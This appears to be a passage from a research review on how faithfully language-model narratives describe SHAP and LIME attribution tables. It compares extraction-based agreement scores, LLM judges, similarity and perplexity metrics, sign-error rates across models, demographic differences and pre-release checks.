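Researchers have automated the check because thousands of narratives are too many to compare with their SHAP tables by hand. Some use a language model to extract the narrative's claims and ordinary code to compare them with the table. Others ask a language model to score the narrative directly, and still others calculate the narrative's similarity to a text written by a person. These methods differ widely in how well they detect simple mistakes such as a wrong sign.

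### Turning the narrative back into a table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give the narrative to a second language model, called the extraction model. Its prompt describes the dataset and names all the features but leaves out the SHAP values, so the model can't copy the correct answers. For each feature in the narrative, the model records the importance rank, the sign of the effect, the feature's value if stated, and any outside reason given for the effect. A program then compares the ranks, signs and values with the original table.

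Take this invented narrative about a loan applicant: "The loan of $15,000 was the main reason for the high risk, and a missed payment added to it. Savings of $2,000 and a good income lowered the risk." The comparison might look like this:

| Feature | Rank: text / table | Sign: text / table | Value: text / table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 1 / 1 | + / + | $15,000 / $15,000 |
| Missed payment | 2 / 3 | + / + | none / 1 |
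| Savings | 3 / 2 | − / − | $2,000 / $3,000 |
| Income | 4 / 4 | − / − | none / $45,000 |

Ranks, signs and values each get their own agreement score, which is the share of entries that match. Write $x_j$ for the extracted entry for feature $j$ and $x_j^*$ for the correct one. If the narrative mentions $n$ features, and the extraction model found no entry for $m$ of them, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{j:\,x_j \neq \varnothing} \mathbb{1}\bigl[x_j = x_j^*\bigr]$$

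where $\varnothing$ marks a missing entry. The example has a sign agreement of 4/4, a rank agreement of 2/4 and a value agreement of 1/2.

### Swapped ranks and missing values

The narrative contains only one mistake about the order, but rank agreement drops to one half because a swap puts two features in the wrong place. The score also ignores how serious the swap is. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, a narrative can go wrong in these ways:

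| Order in the text | Rank agreement | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 2/4 | 5 of 6 |
| D, B, C, A | 2/4 | 1 of 6 |
| B, C, D, A | 0/4 | 3 of 6 |

Swapping the two least important features lowers the score as much as swapping the most important with the least important. Moving A to the end lowers it more, although B, C and D are still in the right order relative to one another. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of each pair of features, distinguishes these cases better, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest it as a possible extension. Neither method uses the size of the attributions, so swapping 0.101 and 0.100 counts as much as swapping 0.30 and 0.10.

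The loan narrative also never states that the missed payment mattered more than the savings. It puts the two factors that raised the risk in one sentence and the two that lowered it in the next. An extraction model that treats the order of mention as the order of importance will still report an error. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn that some rank and sign errors come from this kind of ambiguity rather than from false statements.

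Value agreement depends on how a study treats the two values that the text leaves out. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues exclude them, which gives 1/2, because one of the two stated values is right. He and Martens count them as correct, which gives (1 + 2)/4 = 3/4. Both choices are defensible, since neither study requires a narrative to mention every value, but the two studies' value agreement figures are not comparable. A text that contains no numbers has perfect value agreement under He and Martens' formula, but an undefined score (0/0) under Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' formula.

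Both formulas also need a separate measure of what the text leaves out. In the earlier two-feature example, a text that correctly describes only the loan has perfect agreement but only 67% coverage. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues drop any extracted feature that isn't in the dataset, so inventing a feature doesn't directly lower the score. Because the extraction model records only the sign of an effect, a text can call the largest attribution "slight" without lowering its score, as long as it keeps the ranking clear.

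### How reliable the extraction is

An agreement score is only useful if the extraction model reads the narrative correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this with 60 deliberately falsified narratives. They shuffled the SHAP values among the four features in the table, had GPT-4o write a narrative from the shuffled table, and compared the extracted ranks and signs with those in the original table. The comparison flagged all 60.

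They then ran the extraction on 60 narratives written by members of their own team, and the program flagged eight. They reread these and found that seven contained real mistakes or were too ambiguous to give a clear rank or sign, and one was a false alarm. If the 52 unflagged narratives were all correct, as they assumed, the method wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct texts.

These results are good, but the samples are small. Catching 60 out of 60 faulty texts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and one false alarm in 53 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The falsified texts were also easy to catch, because shuffling four values moves three of them on average and never just one, and a single mismatch was enough to flag a text. The test therefore doesn't show how often the method would miss one wrong sign in an otherwise correct narrative, which is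 probably the more common problem in practice.

He and Martens later found extraction mistakes with all five language models they tested, though some models made fewer than others. In these cases the narrative was right and the extraction model misread it, so the measured agreement was too low. To correct this, they have all five models read the narrative and keep the entry that most agree on. This removes mistakes that only one or two models make, but not those that arise when a sentence is so unclear that most models misread it in the same way. He and Martens did not look for faulty narratives that the extraction models had passed, because there were too many unflagged texts to check by hand.

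### Explingo's Grader

An LLM judge is a language model that scores a text directly, without first listing the text's claims for a program to check. The Grader in Explingo, for example, receives the SHAP explanation and the narrative and applies a rubric that Zytek and colleagues wrote for each measure:

| Measure | Scale | What the top score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 or 1 | No wrong value, SHAP value or direction (omissions are allowed) |
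| Completeness | 0, 1 or 2 | Every feature, with its value and direction |
| Fluency | 0 to 4 | The same style as up to five example texts |
| Conciseness | 0 to 4 | No more than a set number of words per feature |

Ordinary code calculates conciseness from the word count. GPT-4o grades everything else five times per text, and the system averages the results.

To develop the accuracy prompt, Zytek and colleagues wrote 50 narratives and labelled them by hand. Of these, 34 were accurate, eight had wrong values and eight had wrong directions. They first asked GPT-4o only how accurate the information was. It often missed wrong directions if the values were right, and it marked accurate texts as inaccurate for leaving out values. They added an instruction for each problem and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The final Grader matched the human labels on 48 of the 50 narratives. It accepted one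 of the 16 inaccurate texts and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones.

This figure is probably too high for new texts, because Zytek and colleagues kept adjusting the prompt until it reached at least 95% on the same 50 narratives. A judge that accepted every narrative would have scored 68%. Only eight narratives had wrong directions, so the test gives little evidence of how reliably the Grader catches them.

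The Grader did much worse on some of the datasets in the main experiment. It gave every text for one malware dataset an accuracy score of zero in the two best prompt settings, perhaps because it had no averages to check words such as "larger" against.

The Grader's rejection of a correct mushroom text is more worrying, because the SHAP table contained all the information it needed. The table gave +0.15 for having no odour and +0.06 for broad gills, so the Grader only had to check two signs against the text. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious because a mistake about mushrooms can be dangerous. It may also have relied on general knowledge instead of the table. In a sample narrative from the same dataset, a lack of odour is a sign that a mushroom is *less* likely to be poisonous, so the correct text may have looked wrong. If so, the Grader was scoring the text's plausibility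 instead of its match with the table. A program that only compares signs can't make this mistake, although an extraction model might.

Adding the four scores into a total out of 16 obscures differences in accuracy. The malware texts with zero accuracy still averaged 10.8 because they were short and in the right style. Texts from the basic prompt without examples, which had full marks for accuracy and completeness, averaged 11.3. When using such a judge, it is better to look at accuracy separately.

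### High accuracy scores without attributions

LLM judges can also give high scores for accuracy when the narrating model never saw any attributions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied four things: the forecasting model, the explainer (SHAP, LIME or none), the narrating model (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or the much smaller Llama-3-8B) and the prompt, of which there were eight types. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on four measures. The table shows the averages for the three machine-learning models, without a classical statistical model that they tested only with no explainer:

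| Attributions in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts was statistically significant, and it was small. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that attributions add little to the quality of the text.

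The paper introduces accuracy as faithfulness to the attributions, but the judges' rubric covers any information in the prompt, including past consumption and the forecasting model's average error. Under the rubric, judges also should not penalise a text for missing information that the prompt did not supply. An explanation written without attributions can therefore get full marks by correctly repeating last week's consumption, even if its account of why the forecast is high is a guess. The similar accuracy scores don't show that explanations written with and without attributions describe the forecasting model equally well.

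None of the four measures covers completeness either. Lukassen and colleagues print a sample explanation for a forecast of 175 kWh, 23 kWh above the baseline of 152. It correctly lists three effects, with last week's consumption adding about 12 kWh, the season subtracting 8 and a public holiday adding 3. Together these account for only 7 of the 23 kWh, but the accuracy rubric has no rule that would lower the score for leaving out the rest.

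The other measures cover things besides the match between text and table. The helpfulness rubric assesses whether a lay user could tell how close the forecast is likely to be to the true value. The lay relevance rubric includes whether the text helps a user decide whether to trust the forecast. Lay relevance was higher for the best forecasting model (4.53) than for the worst (4.12), but accuracy was about the same for both.

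The choice of narrating model made the largest difference. DeepSeek-R1's texts averaged 4.66 over the four measures, GPT-4o's 4.29 and Llama's 3.90. But DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, and LLM judges are known to favour texts from their own model family. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If DeepSeek-R1 overrated its own texts by 0.4 points, for example, their average would still be 0.2 too high. On accuracy, which is less subjective, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were almost level at 4.71 and 4.73.

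To check the scores, Lukassen and colleagues had both judges rank texts from the eight prompts against one another. The rankings largely matched the scores, but because the same judges produced both, this shows only that the judges were consistent. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people rate the texts, and they note that they did not test whether higher-scoring explanations lead to better decisions.

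### LLM ratings compared with technical tests and human ratings

A better check compares an LLM judge with evidence that doesn't come from a language model. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) did this for the raw outputs of SHAP, LIME and three other explainers, without any narratives. The judge, GPT-5.4, rated each output from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, usefulness for decisions and faithfulness to the model being explained. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a judge can tell if a text matches a table.

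For SHAP and LIME, the faithfulness ratings had almost no relation to the results of a removal test, with a correlation of −0.127. The test removes features one after another, starting with those the explainer ranks highest, and measures how far the model's output moves.

The ratings correlated with stability (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly) at 0.66 to 0.75, depending on the measure. But stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, since an explainer that returned the same table for every input would be perfectly stable. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also point out that SHAP was generally more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which could explain part of the correlation.

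GPT-5.4 had no access to the model being explained, so it couldn't test faithfulness, but it could see which explainer had produced each output. The choice of explainer accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a general judgment of SHAP and LIME more than an assessment of individual explanations. Adding a plot to the text also raised the ratings on all eight qualities, including faithfulness, although a chart of the same attributions is no more faithful than the numbers.

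The comparison with people looks better at first. Forty-eight participants rated explanations of one prediction about whether a customer would leave a telephone company. For the four text-only explanations, people and GPT-5.4 each rated eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings with a correlation of 0.693.

Part of this correlation may have little to do with the explanations. GPT-5.4 generally rated clarity high and usefulness in decisions low. If people did the same, the two sets of ratings would correlate even if they disagreed about which explanation was best. Calculating a separate correlation for each quality avoids this problem, but each uses only four explanations. These correlations range from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for usefulness in decisions, with 0.80 for faithfulness. They are uncertain, since four items in random order reach 0.80 or more one time in six. The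 participants couldn't test faithfulness either, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human judgement to assess it also applies to them.

The ratings also depend on which model is the judge. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated the text-only ratings with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. For faithfulness, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. For overall understandability, the correlation was 0.67 between GPT-5.4 and Claude but about zero between Claude and Mistral.

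### Why text similarity misses wrong signs

An older approach compares the narrative with one that a person wrote about the same case. One method uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, then measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Another common method uses BLEURT, a model trained to score the similarity directly. Both methods need a human-written text for every case, which a deployed system won't have.

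Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that cosine similarity and BLEURT are fairly good at matching narratives about the same case. They compared 60 human-written narratives with 60 by GPT-4o. The closest GPT-4o narrative was the one about the same case for 42 of the human-written narratives by cosine similarity and for 29 by BLEURT.

Recognising a wrong sign is much harder. "The large loan raised the risk" and "the large loan lowered the risk" are about the same subject and differ in only one word out of six. In a full narrative, the difference would be one word out of perhaps 200.

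To measure the effect, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the four features and flipped all the signs before giving the table to the narrating model. They then compared the results with human narratives based on the correct table. Rank agreement fell from at least 0.82 to at most 0.06, and sign agreement from at least 0.96 to at most 0.31. The similarity measures hardly moved. The ranges below cover four runs, and the last column shows perplexity, a measure of the added reasons:

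| Narrating model | Cosine similarity, correct table | Change in cosine similarity | Change in BLEURT | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.926 to 0.930 | −0.011 to −0.002 | −0.022 to −0.016 | −7 to +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.922 to 0.923 | −0.006 to −0.005 | −0.010 to −0.009 | −18 to −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.923 to 0.925 | −0.006 to −0.003 | −0.023 to −0.019 | −1 to +14 |
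| Mistral Large | 0.925 to 0.928 | −0.008 to −0.005 | −0.025 to −0.018 | −16 to −4 |

Both similarity measures fell in every case, so they contain some information about errors. But the drop in cosine similarity is about as large as the difference between two narrating models that both had the correct table. The drop is visible in an average over 60 narratives but would be very hard to see in a single one. The narrating models also restored some of the flipped signs, which made the falsified texts a little more similar to the correct ones. A single wrong sign would presumably have even less effect than a table that is wrong throughout.

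### Why perplexity misses them too

Perplexity doesn't need a human-written text. If a language model gives the $N$ words or word pieces of a sentence the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each based on the words before it, then

$$\text{PPL} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

If every probability is one in four, the perplexity is 4. Less predictable sentences have a higher perplexity. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues hoped that perplexity would expose unreasonable claims, and they report that "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

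Perplexity was used to measure the plausibility of the outside reasons that the extraction model had found in the narratives, such as "scoring goals is a key factor in determining a team's performance". Rewriting 47 of these reasons by hand to make them less sensible raised the perplexity of 42. But when the narrating models wrote reasons for the falsified tables, perplexity did not change consistently. For Llama and Mistral, it fell in all four runs, so the reasons for false attributions looked slightly more plausible than those for the correct ones.

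The likely cause is that a narrating model can give a plausible reason for a wrong attribution, whereas a person falsifying a sensible reason by hand might just negate it. If the table wrongly shows that few attempts at goal helped a football team, the model can write that the team was efficient with its chances, which is an ordinary sentence with low perplexity. He and Martens tried the measure in a pilot experiment and dropped it after finding only negligible differences between narratives before and after correction.

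Perplexity can also penalise a correct narrative. A model may have learned a strange pattern from its data, for example that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. An accurate narrative has to report this, even though that sentence will be less predictable than the false statement that asthma raised the risk.

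## How often the text contradicts the attributions, and why

With a detailed prompt and an ordinary SHAP table, four large language models from 2024 got the direction wrong for 0.4% to 3.8% of features, about as often as people did. Two smaller models tested in October 2026 got it wrong for about a quarter. Errors are most common where an attribution goes against common sense, which is where an explanation could tell the reader something new.

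### Error rates on ordinary tables

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had the four models write about 60 predictions from three datasets (football, credit and school results), with four features in each text. They ran the experiment four times because the output varied even with the randomness setting at zero. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement with the SHAP table across the runs:

| Writer | Signs | Ranks | Values |
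|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3–98.7% | 90.4–97.5% | 96.2–98.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.3–98.8% | 87.9–90.8% | 98.2–98.4% |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 98.3–99.6% | 83.8–86.7% | 98.1–98.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.2% | 82.0–82.9% | 99.4–100% |
| Human writers | 97.1–97.5% | 93.6–96.6% | 93.3–95.4% |

Each run covers about 240 signs, so the models got between one and nine wrong and the human writers six or seven. These counts are too small to rank the writers by sign agreement. The human writers were members of the research team and knew how to read a SHAP table. Their texts were the same in every run, so the three-point spread in their rank agreement must come from the extraction model.

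The models differ more on ranks. Every swap makes two ranks wrong, so a rank agreement of 90% means that at most one in five four-feature texts contains a swap.

Sign agreement looks better than it is, because a reader gets a whole text and not a single feature. If 98% of signs are right and errors are independent, the share of four-feature texts with at least one wrong sign is

$$1 - 0.98^4 = 0.078$$

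If a bank sent out 10,000 such texts, about 780 would get the direction of at least one factor wrong. If the errors clustered in the same texts, fewer people would receive a faulty one, but at least 2% still would.

These results also depend on the prompt. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried a shorter prompt with the same data but fewer instructions. Sign agreement fell from 96–99% to 77–92%, and rank agreement fell from 82–93% to 64–80%. Each model made roughly four to six times as many sign errors with the short prompt. The long prompt includes an instruction to make each feature's rank and sign clear to the reader, so part of the gain may come from wording that is easier for the extraction model to parse.

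He and Martens had DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025, write 100 texts about four features each, and chose the worst of four runs to leave more room for correction. In that run, 95.8% of signs, 99.0% of values and 90.0% of ranks were right, but the check flagged 31 of the 100 texts for at least one error. The 40 wrong ranks normally come at least two to a text, so they account for at most 20 of the flagged texts. The other 11 or more must have been flagged for a sign or value. Some of the 31 flags were mistakes by the extraction model. Texts about eight features were less accurate than texts about four.

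Smaller models with freely downloadable weights also produced many faulty texts. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, checked 2,119 texts by hand and found errors in 22% of those by gpt-oss (20 billion parameters), 32.5% of those by DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) and 41% of those by Qwen3 (30 billion). Only one of their five explainers was SHAP, and they also counted omissions and unsupported causes as errors, so these figures cover much more than wrong signs.

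### Changing implausible signs back

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues falsified tables by reversing their order and flipping their signs, which shows how the narrating models handle input that makes no sense. A falsified table might show that scoring five goals had lowered a football team's chances of supplying the Man of the Match. The rest of the prompt, including the feature values and averages, stayed the same.

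If the models had followed these tables as closely as the ordinary ones, their texts would have matched the original signs in only 0.4% to 3.8% of cases. The actual figures were 15% to 31%. A sign is either plus or minus, so every match with the original table contradicts the table in the prompt. The share of signs that contradicted the prompt was therefore much higher than with ordinary tables:

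| Model | Ordinary tables | Falsified tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |

On the credit data, GPT-4o got every sign right with the ordinary tables and contradicted 36% of the signs in the falsified ones.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues hypothesize that the models' general knowledge overrides the numbers in the prompt. Other researchers had already found that language models sometimes rely on what they learned in training rather than on a supplied text that contradicts it.

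The other two measures fit this explanation. Only 1% to 6% of features appeared at their original rank, and about 98% or more of the stated values were still correct, so the models copied the reversed order and the values but tended not to copy the signs. A wrong order is much less likely to look wrong than a wrong sign, because most people know that goals help a football team, but nobody can tell from general knowledge whether goals mattered more than ball possession to one prediction.

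To test the hypothesis further, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues pooled 320 texts based on falsified student tables and counted which signs the models had changed back. The models made errors most often on the number of classes a student had failed, which makes sense because it is hard to explain why past failures would help a student pass. The changes also went in the intuitive direction. For example, the models tended to write that going out too often was bad for grades.

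However, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out that the direction of the changes is weak evidence. A student with many past failures almost always has a negative SHAP value for that feature, so the falsified value is positive. The only possible sign error is to change it back to negative, which is also the intuitive direction, so random mistakes would have produced the same pattern. The difference between features is better evidence, but it comes from one dataset, and nobody had rated in advance how implausible each sign was.

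A stronger test would replace the feature names with letters, as Kroeger and colleagues did for a different purpose. If the models' explanations then matched the falsified signs, the models' knowledge of the features would have to be the cause of the earlier contradictions.

Some related evidence suggests that feature names matter. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models made financial predictions themselves and then reported how each feature had affected those predictions. The researchers compared these reports with SHAP values computed for the same models. For Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), the two agreed in 50.0% of cases, or 57.2% when the model also had to give reasons. The researchers conclude that associations with the feature names shaped the reports. This task is harder than describing a table, though, because the models had no attributions to copy.

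If the hypothesis is right, a high average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one sign in 20 is surprising, and a narrating model gets 99.5% of the ordinary signs right but only 70% of the surprising ones. Its overall sign agreement is

$$0.95 \times 0.995 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.98$$

About three quarters of its errors would concern the surprising signs. These signs may reveal a fault in the predictive model or an interaction between features, so a developer looking for problems would lose some of the most useful information in the table.

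### Surprising signs in real tables

Real attribution tables also contain counterintuitive signs. In one student table from He and Martens' experiment, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but DeepSeek wrote that it had lowered the chance. He and Martens sorted the 31 flagged texts by cause, and the two main categories were counterintuitive attributions and errors with no identifiable cause.

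Van den Bulck and colleagues provide newer and more detailed figures. Their texts, all written on 29 and 30 October 2026, explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each prompt gave the SHAP values of the top three features. The last column is calculated from the sign agreement and assumes that errors are independent:

| Language model | Released | Signs | Ranks | Values | Texts with a wrong sign |
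|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% | 16% |
| Mistral Large | 2025 | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% | 28% |
| Ministral 14B | 2025 | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% | 64% |

GPT-4.1 has lower sign agreement here than the older GPT-4o had in 2024, but this doesn't mean OpenAI's models got worse. The cases here are probably harder, since the narrating model has to justify a rejection even when some of the main features counted in the person's favour.

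In 86% of sign errors, the explanation presents a favourable feature as a reason for the rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a plausible falsehood. The two smallest models made this error on 51% to 59% of favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The credit data had the lowest average sign agreement, and three feature values accounted for 43% of the sign errors there: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". All three sound risky, but in these cases they lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. GPT-4o mini got 60.5% of the signs right on the credit data and 89% on the law school data, which consist largely of grades and test scores and are easier to interpret.

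Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty texts and found two explanations, the first of which is the one Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always made the model less likely to predict that the employee would leave. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

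The second explanation is that the narrating model misstates facts to justify a decision. In the student cases where the decision was to order remedial classes even though all three top features pushed towards passing, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B described favourable features as risks. They mentioned "challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class.

GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts about an employee. It replaced the employee's feature value with the most common value among promoted employees, then explained why this value counted against the employee. It told people with outside job offers that they had few, and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

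A developer can reduce the second problem by adding the smaller attributions and the average prediction to the prompt, so that the model has the information it needs to answer accurately. This wouldn't fix the error about work experience, because the prompt already gave the correct sign and GPT-4o mini contradicted it.

### One credit explanation, line by line

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) give an example in which a language model seems to have made both kinds of error. They built a credit-risk model, averaged its SHAP and LIME attributions, and had Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model from 2023 (2.7 billion parameters), write the explanations. The applicant is 34, rents a home, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit-risk model predicts a 94% risk of default.

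Phi-2 named four factors and got the direction of three of them wrong. It also omitted the largest:

| Factor | Attribution | Phi-2's text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | not mentioned |
| Home ownership (renting) | positive | raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 | raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | raises risk |

The loan amount's attribution is almost three times that of the next factor, and a loan as large as a year's income is an obvious reason for concern. An applicant who read Phi-2's text would not learn that asking for less money might matter. The text describes the venture loan as the "unique factor" that sets this case apart.

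The prompt listed the four strongest factors and stated in words whether each increased or decreased risk, so Phi-2 can't simply have misread a minus sign. Age was not among the four. Phi-2 must have taken it from the applicant's profile, which gave no attributions.

Pratama and Tseng blame prior knowledge. In their view, Phi-2 has learned that venture loans are speculative, that young borrowers are risky and that a high income is good. This could explain the error about the venture loan, and perhaps the one about age, though 34 is not especially young. It can't explain why Phi-2 wrote that income raised the risk, because the belief that a high income is good agrees with the attribution.

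The need to justify a decision better explains that error. The prompt gave the risk as high, and Phi-2 may have treated whatever it found in the profile as a reason for it. The prompt also listed the features that matter most across all applicants and those to which the predictions are most sensitive, without indicating whether each feature raises or lowers the risk. Income is third in the first list and first in the second, which may also have led Phi-2 to mention it. Pratama and Tseng also point out that the sign of the income attribution varies a lot between applicants, but this doesn't explain why a text would contradict the sign in its own prompt.

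This is a single case, and Pratama and Tseng state that it can't provide an error rate. They took it from the worked example that comes with their code, not from a random sample. Phi-2 is also far smaller than any model of known size in the October 2026 comparison. The case does show that a restrictive prompt doesn't guarantee text that matches the attributions. Pratama and Tseng had limited the number of factors and set Phi-2 to choose the most likely next word every time, so it would write the same wrong text again if given the same prompt.

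### Differences between social groups

Errors that depend on particular feature values can affect some groups more than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested this for characteristics such as sex, race, age and health, which the predictive models had not used. They generated texts with these characteristics in the prompt, without them, and with one swapped, for example by presenting a woman as a man. If the swap changes the text, the stated characteristic caused the change. If a difference between groups remains when the characteristic is hidden or swapped, it comes from the rest of the person's profile.

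They found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness, 34 in which features the text mentions, and six in tone.

The differences in faithfulness between groups come mostly from differences in their profiles. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini nearly always misdescribed one to five years of experience, regardless of the employee's sex or age. This value was more common among younger employees and among women (53%, compared with 26% of men). As a result, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The gap by age was similar, at 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones. Presenting the younger employees as older left their figure almost unchanged, at 32%.

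None of the 19 differences occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a clear gap to appear. Van den Bulck and colleagues could not identify a cause for six of the 19.

In contrast, the differences in which features a text mentions come mainly from the labels, and they affect the most faithful model too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for half of the 34 differences. For example, presenting non-white applicants as white reduced the share of its law school texts with a disclaimer about race and gender from 38% to 10%.

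GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its texts for students in poor health and 2% of those for students in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, GPT-4o mini wrote that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it. When Van den Bulck and colleagues changed the label of students in good health to "bad", the share of texts that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

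Some differences in content are harmless or even useful. For example, women in the law school data more often had an above-average grade, and the narrating models tended to mention good grades. Mentioning a real strength tailors the text to the person, which a disclaimer that depends on race does not do.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured tone by counting positive and negative words from a standard list:

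$$\text{tone} = \frac{\text{positive} - \text{negative}}{\text{positive} + \text{negative}}$$

GPT-4.1's texts for students averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. Presenting the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36, so the label seems to be the cause. But the effect is small. In a text with 20 words from the scoring word list, replacing one positive word with a negative one lowers the score by 0.10, which is more than the gap between girls and boys. The list is also crude, because it was developed for product reviews and counts "risk" as negative even where "credit risk" is just the name of what the model predicts.

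Leaving the protected characteristics out of the prompt removes most of the differences that come from labels, but it doesn't correct the false statements about work experience and can cause new errors. GPT-4o mini stated 84% of feature values correctly for women in the employment data when the prompt left these characteristics out, compared with 96% when it included them. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant differences between groups only when they combined the two most faithful models with prompts that left the characteristics out. With 100 people per dataset, they could have missed small differences.

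Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that organisations with less money will give people less faithful explanations, but at the prices they list, a 250-word text by Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about a quarter of a cent to generate, plus the cost of processing the prompt. Privacy is probably a stronger reason to choose a small model that runs on the organisation's own computers, though the organisation would have to expect more errors in the texts.

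## Checking and correcting the text before anyone reads it

A program can compare a narrative with the attributions and hold the text back if they don't match. After Phi-2 misdescribed a credit decision, Pratama and Tseng proposed three simple checks, any of which would have stopped that text:

- Every feature in the text was among those supplied in the prompt.
- Every stated direction matches the sign of the attribution.
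- The text names the feature with the largest attribution.

### The three checks on one text

Suppose the prompt in the earlier six-feature example includes only the three largest SHAP values, and the narrating model writes: "The applicant's savings raised the risk of default. A missed payment and a short credit history raised it further."

| Feature | In the prompt | SHAP value | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
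| Large loan | yes | +0.30 | not mentioned |
| Savings | yes | −0.12 | raised the risk |
| Missed payment | yes | +0.10 | raised the risk |
| Short credit history | no | none | raised the risk |

This text fails every check. It mentions credit history, which was not in the prompt. It also gives the wrong direction for savings and omits the loan. This version would pass: "The large loan was the main reason for the risk, a missed payment added to it, and savings lowered it."

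The text "The large loan slightly raised the risk, and savings of $30,000 lowered it because they show good character" would also pass the checks, even if the applicant has only $3,000, because the checks don't cover sizes, feature values or added reasons. They also miss most ranking errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that 82% of the rank errors in their texts put the correct three features in the wrong order, and a text with this error still passes because it names the largest feature.

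Some of these gaps are easy to close. A program can compare feature values as well as signs, and it can check whether the numbers add up. Pan and colleagues' audit checks the arithmetic and also requires the text to declare any part of the estimate that the listed features don't explain. In the example, a text that gave the average risk, the three supplied contributions and the prediction without mentioning the missing 18 points would fail.

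Pratama and Tseng write that their checks need no language model and take microseconds. This is true of the comparison, but a program first has to identify the text's claims, and simple rules do this badly. Musicco and colleagues tried both rules and a language model on short texts from their version of Explingo. Rules that looked for phrases such as "positive contribution" found matching directions for only 7.5% of features, whereas GPT-5.4-mini found them for 99.9%. A check based on those rules would have rejected nearly every text, so in practice the direction check needs either an extraction model or a narrating model that sticks to fixed phrases.

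### What to do with a text that fails

The system can prompt the narrating model to rewrite the text, or fall back on a format that needs no language model, such as the template Pratama and Tseng recommend. A SHAP chart is another option for readers who have learned to interpret one, such as the clinicians in the interview study, but not for most loan applicants.

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, built a system for industrial monitoring that uses fault detectors instead of SHAP. When a reading such as the level in a tank looks wrong, the detectors decide whether the process changed, the instrument failed or the data became corrupted on the way. A language model then explains the decision. Six rules check the reply's format, length, stated cause, numbers and recommended next step, and whether any sentence asserts a different cause.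 If a reply breaks a rule or the language model doesn't respond, the operator gets a template explanation that always passes these checks. When Klymenko simulated server failures, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds.

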